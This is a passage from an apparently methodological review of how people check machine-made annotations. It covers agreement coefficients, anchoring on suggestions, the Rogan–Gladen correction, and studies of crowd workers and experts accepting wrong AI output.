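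Switching coefficients can also change how strong the agreement appears. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability coefficients*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses. On the Landis and Koch scale, the kappa would be "moderate" and the AC1 "substantial". A guide for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warns against using the scale for AC1.

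Testing whether kappa is above zero is more useful here than usual, because raters who accept annotations at random have a kappa of zero, and a value clearly above zero at least rules out random acceptance. Cohen thought such a test trivial because researchers normally expect much more than chance agreement.

### GPT-4's list of faults in conversations

Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) report high acceptance with a low kappa in *SODA-EVAL*. In March 2024, they had GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) look for faults in more than 120,000 replies from 10,000 conversations invented by GPT-3.5. In one conversation, a hairdresser suggests starting with a short cut because the client can always go longer later, and GPT-4 flagged a lack of common sense.

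To validate GPT-4's work, three people checked each of 200 replies with GPT-4's list of faults in view. Mendonça and colleagues recruited ten volunteers from their own research lab, rather than crowd workers, for this and a second task. All were graduates with a background in language technology or linguistics, and most were fluent but non-native speakers of English.

On average, the annotators considered 86% of GPT-4's results correct, and individual rates ranged from 77% to 91%. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.36, which Mendonça and colleagues describe as fair to moderate.

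The two figures are compatible. If two annotators each accept 86% of the results in a yes-or-no check, a kappa of 0.36 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 0.85. When one annotator rejects a result, the other also rejects it about 45% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. The annotators were clearly not accepting results at random, but a second annotator would have accepted more than half of the results that the first rejected. AC1 for the same answers would be about 0.80.

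Some of the disagreement probably arose because some annotators were stricter than others. If the annotators with acceptance rates of 77% and 91% had judged the same replies, their kappa could not have exceeded 0.50, even if the strict one had rejected every reply that the lenient one rejected.

These are only estimates, because the real task had three possible answers. Annotators gave a 0 if GPT-4 flagged a nonexistent fault or missed a clear one, a 1 if it missed an additional fault or described one badly, and a 2 if its result was right. Mendonça and colleagues do not state whether a 1 counted towards the 86%, or whether kappa treated a 1 and a 2 as a full disagreement.

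The 86% also covers more than the faults GPT-4 detected. In 30.5% of the 200 replies, GPT-4 had found nothing wrong, and agreeing with that counted as a correct result too. The annotators were also told to judge only objective faults, although GPT-4 had flagged a lack of engagement, which the researchers class as subjective, in 23.5% of the replies. Acceptance varied a good deal between types of result:

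| GPT-4's result | Share of the 200 replies | Majority judged it correct |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 30.5% | 92% |
| Contradicts or ignores what came before | 21.5% | 77% |
| Lacks common sense | 8% | 73% |
| Repeats earlier information | 9% | 61% |

GPT-4 mostly erred by flagging faults that the annotators did not think were there. Mendonça and colleagues argue that flagging too much is better than flagging too little. The 61% is still the right figure for judging how far to trust a flagged repetition, although it is based on only 18 replies.

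The instructions may have contributed to that low figure. The version printed in the paper defines repetition as inferring information that is not in the conversation, which is the definition of an unsupported assumption, and it gives the definition of repetition under "fluency". If the annotators used this version, some may have rejected correct labels by following it.

Mendonça and colleagues averaged kappa over pairs of annotators. This is common, but Artstein and Poesio consider it better practice to use a coefficient designed for several raters. Neither method would show how many rejections the annotators shared. Mendonça and colleagues do give one such count, the 13 cases in which all three annotators agreed that GPT-4 was wrong.

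### What to report

The full table of answers is the most useful summary a researcher can publish. For two raters and a yes-or-no question, it contains four numbers, from which a reader can calculate every coefficient described here. For three or more raters, the equivalent is the number of annotations that all, some or none of them accepted. Publishing each person's individual answers, as Gu and colleagues did, is even more useful.

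Each rater's acceptance rate should accompany the table. A rate of 99% is a reason to check whether that rater was reading, and a wide range across raters suggests that they understood the question differently.

The researcher can then report agreement on accepted and rejected annotations separately. Agreement on rejections is twice the number of annotations both raters rejected, divided by the two raters' total rejections. In the first example, that is (2 × 333) / (540 + 540), or 0.62. Agreement on acceptances is calculated the same way.

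| | Acceptance rate | Agreement on acceptances | Agreement on rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters, 50% of annotations right | 52.5% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Careful raters, 90% right | 86.5% | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Careful raters, 98% right | 93.3% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Raters who accept 99% without looking | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Agreement on acceptances is high in every row and indicates little about how carefully raters check the annotations. Agreement on rejections reveals raters who do not look at them, but it depends on the program's accuracy much as kappa does, so it is also a poor way to compare studies of different programs.

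Kappa also depends on the small number of items that raters reject. In a sample of 200 annotations with 90% right, the two careful raters would each reject about 27, with about 17 rejected by both. A 95% confidence interval for their kappa would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.7. James recommends publishing such an interval with every coefficient, and making it narrow enough to be useful often requires a larger sample.

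When a program is nearly perfect, no summary of the raters' answers does much to distinguish careful raters from random clickers. If 99.9% of annotations are right, careful raters' agreement on rejections falls to 0.07 and their kappa to 0.01, which look the same as random clicking in a sample of ordinary size. To tell them apart, the requester needs to deliberately insert some wrong annotations.

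## Why agreement and acceptance are not correctness

Papers that report agreement between raters usually want to persuade the reader that the machine's annotations are right. Written out in full, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Several raters checked the machine's annotations and mostly gave the same answers.
2. Raters who give the same answers are reliable.
3. These reliable raters confirmed most of the annotations.
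4. Therefore most of the annotations are right.

The counts of matching answers and confirmations are seldom in doubt, but inferring reliability or correctness from them is less certain. Agreement is good evidence of reliability only if the raters reached their answers independently. Even reliable raters, who would give the same answers if asked again, can make the same mistakes every time.

### Raters who miss the same errors

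Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 image labels wrong. Half of these errors are obvious, such as a dog labelled "teapot", and half are plausible, such as one breed of terrier labelled as another. Every rater accepts the 900 correct labels and the 50 plausible errors, and rejects the 50 obvious errors.

Any two of these raters give identical answers to all 1,000 items, so kappa, alpha and AC1 all equal 1. Agreement on rejections, which detected the raters who click yes without looking, is also 1. Yet the raters confirm half of the errors, and about 5% of the 950 confirmed labels are wrong. Hiring more raters would not help, because they would all miss the same 50 errors.

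No real group is this uniform, but milder cases are easy to find. When Tsipras and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers about one dog breed at a time, many workers said yes to breeds that could not all be right. They made the same mistakes because they had the same gap in their knowledge.

### Agreement that comes from the suggestion

Raters can also make matching mistakes because they have all seen the same machine annotation. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. Each person is right 80% of the time, as is a program, and all their mistakes are independent. A researcher then shows everyone the program's answers. Each person adopts the program's answer on a random half of the questions and answers the rest as before.

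| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 76% |
| Kappa between two raters | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| A rater agrees with the program | 68% | 84% |
| The majority of five raters is right | 94% | 86% |

Individual raters are no more accurate than before, but their kappa rises from "fair" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. The majority vote becomes less accurate because, when the program is wrong, each rater now has only a 40% chance of being right, so the majority usually agrees with the program.

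Schroeder and colleagues found that Prolific workers adopted most of GPT-4's suggested labels, and they write that shared suggestions inherently raise measures of agreement. A researcher who treats this agreement as a good sign needs reason to think that the model's interpretation of each label is better than people's, which is hard to establish on a subjective task.

### Editing the output of two parsers

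The best-designed test of this problem predates large language models and used trained annotators, who should be harder to sway than crowd workers. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied anchoring, the influence of a first suggested answer on the judgment that follows. Annotators marked each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. In "dogs bark", for example, "dogs" is a noun that depends on "bark" as its subject. Programs called taggers and parsers produce the same analysis, and many projects have built their reference data by having people correct a parser's output.

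The annotators were five MIT students who were majoring or minoring in linguistics. They had trained for two months and then annotated for five more. The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, Berzak and colleagues gave the five students different jobs at random:

- One annotated the sentence from scratch.
- Another reviewed that annotation and corrected it.
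- Another reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo.
- Another reviewed the output of a different parser, RBG.
- The last judged the results wherever the three reviewed versions differed.

Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced what they were reading. The line for each word ended in a mark, and reviewers had to either delete the mark to approve the line or type their corrections after it, so they could not approve a word by skipping it.

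This produced three reference versions of the same sentences, and Berzak and colleagues scored both parsers against each. The scores below are the percentage of words for which a parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

| Reference version | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4 | 87.9 |

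The two parsers scored equally well against the human version. When the reference was a corrected copy of one parser's output, that parser scored clearly higher than the other, and its measured errors fell by 36% on average. Each parser also scored slightly better against the corrected copy of the other's output than against the human version, presumably because the two share some tendencies.

Higher scores alone do not show that the reviewers let errors through. They might have kept correct analyses that the human annotators had missed. The judges' choices count against this. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the human one in 62% to 64% of its disagreements with the Turbo version, and in 57% to 61% of its disagreements with the RBG version. (The lowest of these figures, for RBG's parts of speech, was not statistically significant.)

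The comparison somewhat favours the human version, because two people worked on it and only one worked on each parser's output. In 1993 the researchers who built the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically annotated English, had found the opposite, that corrected tagger output was better than annotation from scratch. Berzak and colleagues changed that experiment by having judges rank the versions and adding a review of the human annotations. If the added review explains the different result, a requester who can afford only one person per item may still do better with the program's suggestions.

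Most of the harm came from analyses that only one parser had proposed. When a reviewer approved one of these and the human version differed, judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the same analysis, judges preferred the human version only 52% to 58% of the time. Berzak and colleagues suggest having people review the annotations on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

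That advice works only if the programs rarely make the same mistakes, which may not be true of language models on subjective tasks. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an F1 score of 0.62, well above either model's score against the labels of unassisted people. The two models may have been right more often than the people, or they may have shared an interpretation that the people did not hold.

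### Ratings, housing comments and videos

Mendonça and colleagues had people check GPT-4's lists of faults in conversations. They also had five volunteers from their lab rate each of 100 replies as a whole, from 1 to 5, after reading only the conversation so far. The volunteers then saw GPT-4's list of faults, but not its score, and could change their rating.

Agreement between the annotators, measured as the average correlation between each person's ratings and the group's mean, rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and the correlation with GPT-4's scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Mendonça and colleagues take this as a sign that the lists could help crowd workers notice more faults.

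Annotators revised their ratings only for replies in which GPT-4 had flagged something, and most revisions lowered the rating. This could be because GPT-4 had pointed out real faults or because people marked down whatever it criticised. Hiding GPT-4's score was sensible, but the annotators still saw the faults it had listed before choosing that score, and so saw much of what the score was based on. Mendonça and colleagues had no group that re-rated the replies without the list.

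In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had annotators label social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. The annotators labelled one set of comments on their own, then corrected a language model's labels for another set. Here too, they agreed with one another much more in the second round. They also used the labels in different proportions and combined them differently.

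The two rounds used different comments, so the second set might have been clearer or about different things. Francis and colleagues checked for this by looking at the model's own labels, which did not shift in the same way between the sets. A difference in the comments is therefore unlikely to explain the change in the annotators' labels. Practice could still explain it, since the annotators had more experience by the second round and might have agreed more anyway.

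*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about suggestions. Eighteen university volunteers divided 30 videos into segments and labelled each segment as normal or abnormal (a crime, accident or catastrophe). Three people annotated each video from scratch. Three others saw segments suggested by a program that groups similar frames, and had to copy a suggestion into their own workspace to use it.

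Suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds. Agreement was 0.67 within the group that saw them and 0.62 within the other group, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. To test whether people were accepting bad suggestions, the researchers compared each person's work with the consensus of all six annotators. The two groups scored almost the same, 0.64 and 0.63, and the researchers concluded in their 2025 preprint that suggestions did not distort people's judgment.

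This test could easily miss a shared bias, because three of the six people whose annotations formed the consensus had seen the program's suggestions. If the program pulled those three towards a wrong boundary, it also pulled the consensus towards it. These three agreed with one another more than the unassisted annotators did, so they probably influenced the consensus disproportionately. A better test would compare both groups with a consensus of unassisted annotators only, leaving out the person being tested. Gutiérrez and colleagues are more careful in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where they call the study a pilot and report only that they observed no large overall shift away from the human consensus.

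### Telling error removal from deference

Machine suggestions may increase agreement because they help people make fewer mistakes. Two raters who each overlook different faults will disagree, but if both see suggestions that mark those faults, they will agree and be right.

Some of the rise surely comes from this, or just from taking another look. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), people recruited through SageMaker Ground Truth answered 709 multiple-choice maths questions, then saw their own answers again and could revise them. They received no new information, but their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. When they guessed the ratings for 908 film reviews, their average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00 after revision. The annotators in Mendonça and colleagues' study might also have improved on a second look without GPT-4's help.

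Berzak and colleagues measured how review affects agreement when annotators do not work from a shared suggestion. Two students annotated each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the versions. Agreement rose from 94.8% to 95.7% on parts of speech and from 88.3% to 90.3% on dependencies and relations. Review removed about 17% of the disagreement in both cases. In the Penn Treebank study, by contrast, agreement on parts of speech was 92.8% when annotators worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected the same tagger's output, a 51% reduction in disagreement.

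Anchoring does not explain the whole gap between 17% and 51%. The Penn Treebank annotators were less experienced, so they made more careless errors, many of which a good tagger removes. But the figures suggest that a shared starting point can raise agreement well beyond what separate reviews achieve.

To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs correct answers from people who never saw the machine's suggestions, and enough items that the machine got wrong.

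| | Items the machine got right | Items the machine got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestions only remove errors** | Agreement and accuracy rise | Accuracy does not fall |
| **Raters defer to suggestions** | Agreement and accuracy rise | Accuracy falls, and raters agree on the machine's answer |

Both explanations predict the same result on items the program got right. A good program gets most items right, so an average over all items can hide a large drop on the items it got wrong. The experiment should also include a group that answers twice without suggestions, to show how much of the improvement comes from answering a second time.

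To test this on Mendonça and colleagues' ratings, one group would see GPT-4's original lists of faults, another would see lists with some false faults added, and a third would rate the replies again with no list. If ratings fell as much for false faults as for real ones, the higher agreement would mostly be deference to the lists.

### From the acceptance rate to accuracy

The acceptance rate has a simpler relation to correctness, which a little algebra makes exact. Let *p* be the machine's accuracy, the share of its annotations that are right. Let *a* be the share of right annotations that raters accept, and *b* the share of wrong ones they accept, which is the false acceptance rate. The acceptance rate *A* counts both kinds:

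*A* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Moving *b* to the left gives *A* − *b* = *p*(*a* − *b*), and therefore:

*p* = (*A* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose raters accept 92% of all annotations, including 98% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The machine's accuracy is then (0.92 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60), or about 84%. Out of 1,000 annotations, 842 are right and 158 are wrong. Raters confirm 825 of the right ones and 95 of the wrong ones, so about 10% of the confirmed annotations are still wrong, compared with 16% before the check.

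The same 92% could correspond to very different shares of correct annotations, depending on how many wrong ones the raters accept. In the next table, raters accept 98% of correct annotations in every case.

| Wrong annotations that raters accept | Machine's accuracy | Confirmed annotations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 0% |
| 20% | 92% | 2% |
| 50% | 88% | 7% |
| 60% | 84% | 10% |
| 70% | 79% | 16% |
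| 80% | 67% | 29% |

The 50% row matches the rule of thumb at Statistics Sweden, and the 70% row matches the worst American results that Harris cites. Workers in Gu and colleagues' study also rated 92% of GPT-4's critiques as good, but nobody has measured *a* and *b* for those workers, so we cannot tell which row applies.

An acceptance rate can also be lower than the program's accuracy. The two careful raters in the earlier example accepted only 86.5% of the output of a program that was right 90% of the time. This happens when a program is so accurate that false rejections outnumber false acceptances.

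Majority votes do not necessarily help. If three raters each accept 60% of wrong annotations, and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will accept 65% of the wrong ones. The vote does worse than a single rater because each rater accepts more than half of the errors. If the requester instead keeps only annotations that all three accept, just 22% of the wrong ones pass, but 6% of the right ones are lost. About 4% of the confirmed annotations would then be wrong. Requiring all three to agree works only when raters miss different errors, because a plausible error that they all miss still passes.

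### The Rogan–Gladen estimator and its limits

Epidemiologists know the formula for *p* as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease. A right annotation corresponds to a person with the disease and a rater's yes to a positive test, so *a* is the test's sensitivity and 1 − *b* is its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' output.

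The estimator depends on several conditions:

- The raters must accept right annotations at a different rate from wrong ones. If *a* equals *b*, then *A* equals them both whatever the machine's accuracy is, so the answers carry no information about it.
- The values of *a* and *b* must hold for the annotations in question. A requester usually measures them on a separate calibration sample with known answers, such as one with seeded errors, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, consider the lack of suitable information about these rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the method.
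- The known answers must themselves be correct.
- The usual formula for the margin of error assumes that the calibration sample and the main sample are independent, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states.

The hardest condition to meet is that *a* and *b* carry over from the calibration sample. In the example of the dog labelled "teapot", suppose the calibration sample contained only obvious errors. Raters would catch them all, so the requester would set *b* to 0. With an acceptance rate of 95%, the formula would then give a machine accuracy of 95% instead of the true 90%, and an error rate among confirmed labels of zero instead of 5%.

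*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation. It used 164 pairs with known answers to correct a program's judgments of whether items from different reviews were similar. This required assuming that the program's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs. Reusing old values of *a* and *b* after switching to a better program is also risky, because its remaining errors are likely to be the plausible ones.

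The formula can give an impossible estimate. If raters accept 99% of the annotations but accepted only 98% of the correct ones in the calibration sample, the estimated accuracy is 103%. This may be due to chance in a small sample, or the calibration sample may not represent the real annotations.

Even when all the conditions hold, the estimate can be very imprecise. If the requester checks *n* annotations and measures *a* on *m* right ones and *b* on *r* wrong ones, the variance that Edwards and colleagues give is, in the notation used here:

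variance of *p* = [*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + *a*(1 − *a*)*p*²/*m* + *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)²/*r*] / (*a* − *b*)²

The three terms in the brackets represent the uncertainty in the acceptance rate, in *a* and in *b*. Dividing by the square of *a* − *b* makes all three larger, and much larger when *a* and *b* are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same problem when language models grade output.

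With 1,000 checked annotations and a calibration sample of 100 right and 100 wrong ones, the 84% accuracy estimate in the worked example has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 93%. If raters accepted 80% of wrong annotations instead of 60%, the estimate would be 67%, with an interval from about 47% to 87%. The uncorrected acceptance rate of 92% looks much more precise, with an interval of 90% to 94%, but it measures how often raters accept annotations, not how often the annotations are correct.

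Small calibration samples can make a correction nearly useless. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer's results differed by 11.3 percentage points between two versions of an experiment. The correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, but with 48 calibration items per version, the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. More calibration items would have narrowed it, but the result would still have depended on the assumption that the error rates carried over.

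A requester who can get expert labels can estimate accuracy directly. If experts label a random sample of 200 machine annotations and find 84% correct, the interval is about 79% to 89%. This is narrower than the interval for the corrected estimate from 1,000 crowd checks and 200 calibration items, and it requires no assumptions about the crowd. The correction makes more sense when expert labels for the real annotations are too expensive, or when the requester already has good estimates of *a* and *b* for the same workers and the same kind of error.

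## How often raters accept wrong machine output, and why

The share of wrong annotations that raters accept can vary widely, even within one task. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, crowd workers accepted 18% of values with a misspelt number but 69% of values that broke one of the task's rules. Other experiments suggest that the share also depends on what appears beside the annotation and how much work it takes to reject it.

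### Three explanations for accepting a wrong answer

A rater may accept a wrong annotation to save effort or because of anchoring, which can happen whoever made the suggestion. Another possible cause is automation bias, which means relying too much on a suggestion because it comes from a machine.

All three lead to the same click on "yes", but they predict different results when a requester changes the task.

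| Change to the task | If anchoring is the cause | If automation bias is the cause | If saving effort is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen credits the suggestion to a person | No change | Fewer acceptances | No change |
| Raters first see the program make mistakes | No change | Fewer acceptances | Little change |
| Every rejection requires a correction | No change | No change | More acceptances |
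| Raters give their own answer first | Fewer acceptances | Little change | Fewer acceptances, since they have already done the work |

Trust in machines cannot fully explain why raters accept wrong output. Berzak and colleagues' reviewers let many errors through without knowing whether a person or a parser had made them. Schroeder and colleagues' workers adopted most of GPT-4's labels whether or not the screen mentioned AI. Anchoring or a wish to save effort could explain both results. Trust and saving effort also overlap, since someone who trusts a program has a good reason not to spend time checking its output.

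### Planted errors in emissions tables

Beck and colleagues designed their experiment to test trust and effort, and registered their predictions in advance. They recruited 2,784 workers in the United States through Prolific and paid each of them £1.95. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above one table, for example, was the sentence "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether this was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 its purchased electricity and Scope 3 its other indirect emissions.)

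No AI had produced these values. The researchers wrote them and modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project, for which experts had already determined the right values. They varied three features of the task, each in two versions, which made eight groups:

- Half of the workers had to type the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. The others only had to reject it.
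- The AI's values for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the workers learned just before they started that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the accuracy results. The AI's value was wrong for four of them and right for three.

| Error in the AI's value | How often workers caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
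| Number from the wrong cell, for another year or scope | About 77% |
| Number that the task's rules excluded | 31% |

The low figure for rule errors could mean that workers deferred to the AI or that they did not understand the rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. Misunderstanding probably explains much of it. The AI's value for a table from BlackBerry's report was right, but workers needed to know about two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. If workers had deferred to the AI whenever they were unsure, most would have accepted this value too. They seem to have trusted their own mistaken reading of the table.

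Because every worker saw suggestions, we don't know how many of the accepted errors they would have made on their own.

Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer values, as the effort explanation predicts. They accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for workers who could reject a value without correcting it. The difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but it disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for workers' characteristics and the time they spent. Some workers probably accepted a doubtful value to avoid the extra work. Others may have gone back to the table for the right value and found that the AI's value was correct, which would explain the drop in false rejections.

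An accuracy of 66% to 68% is modest for this set of tables. A worker who rejected every value would have scored 57%, because the AI was wrong more often than it was right.

Three wrong values in a row at the start made no real difference to how workers judged the remaining tables. This counts against the idea that raters form a quick opinion of a program and then stop checking. But workers can lose trust in a program only if they notice its mistakes, and some workers would have missed these three.

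The bonus made no real difference either. It was £0.75, more than a third of the basic fee, but only one worker in ten could win it. Extra effort would also have done little to help workers who misunderstood the rules.

Workers' attitudes to AI had a clearer effect. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had completed a seemingly unrelated survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong values and were less accurate, even after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time. This fits automation bias, although people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. Workers who had not taken the survey behaved much like the respondents who viewed AI more favourably, so an ordinary Prolific sample may lean towards accepting machine output.

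Sceptics aren't necessarily better checkers in general, because they also rejected more right values. This lowers accuracy only a little when most values are wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong values and accepts 80% of right ones, while a trusting worker catches 60% and accepts 90%. On Beck and colleagues' seven tables, the sceptic would be slightly more accurate, at 74% against 73%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the trusting worker would be more accurate, at 87% against 79%. The sceptic would still let fewer errors through, so the better choice depends on whether false acceptances or false rejections do the requester more harm.

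Ten tables may also be too few to show what happens when people tire. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that, in a separate task, people labelling statements as hateful or offensive became slightly less likely to apply those labels as the task went on. Tiredness could explain this, but so could a gradual change in what they considered offensive.

### Explanations of wrong answers

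Language models can give a reason for each label, which requesters might hope will help raters spot mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations with 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam.

The AI was RoBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. Bansal and colleagues chose the items so that workers alone would be about as accurate, which meant the workers and the model could correct each other's mistakes.

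Some workers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that favoured the AI's answer. For the exam questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

Help from the AI improved accuracy in all three tasks. For beer reviews, accuracy rose from 82% to 89% when workers saw the AI's answer and confidence. Workers who also saw highlights explaining the answer reached 88%, so the explanations added nothing. For beer reviews and exam questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Workers seem to have treated the explanations as a reason to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

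Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, workers who saw its explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and workers on this task were the most likely to report ignoring the AI. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers learned from the obvious mistakes to rely on it less. The mistakes may have affected their trust because workers in this experiment were told after every answer whether they had been right.

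Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested fluent explanations written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Eighty workers from Prolific each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims, such as one about how many spacecraft had visited Neptune, came from a collection that people had written to fool other readers. Each of five groups of 16 workers saw a different kind of help. GPT-3.5's explanations included a verdict on each claim, and 78% of these verdicts were right.

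| What workers saw with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| The passages and GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Workers did about as well overall with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But the explanation helped only when GPT-3.5 was right.

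An accuracy of 35% on a true-or-false question means that workers accepted GPT-3.5's wrong verdict 65% of the time. Workers without any help gave the same wrong answers 51% of the time because the claims were hard, so the explanation added about 14 percentage points. People were likely to make the other mistakes anyway. Each figure in the last column comes from only about 70 answers, because each worker saw an average of four or five claims with a wrong verdict.

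Many workers wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others. Beck and colleagues' workers averaged 54 seconds on tables with wrong values and 55 on tables with right ones. Workers in both experiments seem to have had little sense of which items needed more time.

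RoBERTa and GPT-3.5 are obsolete, so requesters should not apply these rates to current models. In 41% of the cases where workers overruled a wrong explanation from GPT-3.5, they did so because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled a claim about a man's death and burial false, then listed facts that showed it was true. Newer models make fewer mistakes and probably contradict themselves less often, so raters would see fewer wrong explanations but might accept a larger share of them.

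### Reviewers who rejected machine output

Several projects with medical texts have had better results from showing people a program's marks, a practice called pre-annotation. In *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2014) tested it on clinical trial announcements and found no harmful bias. Beck and colleagues object that studies like this often measure quality by agreement between annotators, which can rise when they all see the same suggestions. This objection weakens the result but does not show that the annotators were biased.

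For *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (2021), two annotators marked details that could identify patients in 2,100 pathology reports. Pre-annotation by a program made the work faster with little difference in quality, but the researchers warn that a less accurate program might do harm.

Reviewers of medical texts also delete many machine annotations. *MedLexSp* (2023) describes a project in which a program marked 56,343 medical terms in 1,200 Spanish texts. After people revised them, 46,699 remained, a drop of 17%. Many deletions needed little judgment. For example, when the program had marked both "dolor" (pain) and "dolor de cabeza" (headache) in the same phrase, reviewers removed the more general term. The totals do not show how many less obvious errors reviewers left in.

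*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of written critiques, is closer to Gu and colleagues' study, in which workers checked GPT-4's critiques. The OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on faults in computer code. Contractors wrote their own critiques of the same kind of code, sometimes starting from a form already containing CriticGPT's comments. They could run the code and look things up, and they took about fifty minutes per item.

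The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments or kept them unchanged, and less often edited comments or added new ones. They may have been partly trying to save effort, since deleting a comment takes a click and adding one requires finding another fault. But some comments may have been good enough to need no editing.

Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. Critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those by contractors working alone. The contractors with CriticGPT's help had therefore removed many of its bad comments but accepted others. McAleese and colleagues did not plant false comments, so their results do not give a false acceptance rate.

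Contractors reviewed ChatGPT answers that someone had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT had flagged a problem and contractors could read its critique, they decided 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from real faults that people had overlooked. Some could come from contractors deferring to CriticGPT, and some from the choice of items, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

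People can also be too ready to overrule a machine. Bansal and colleagues list earlier studies in which people helped by a program did better than people alone but worse than the program alone. In one of these, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% when they saw the program's answers. The program alone reached 87%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

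### Expertise, pay or the task

Experts also defer to machine output, so expertise alone may not explain why OpenAI's contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, deleted so much. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four specialists in international policy assigned topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist worked on one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without, and different specialists worked on the two versions of each transcript.

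Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, experts chose 44% of the topics it had assigned. When they could see the suggestions, they chose 71% and worked at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation because they had to speak their thoughts aloud while research assistants took notes. The study had no correct answers apart from the experts' own, so some of the additional topics may have been good suggestions.

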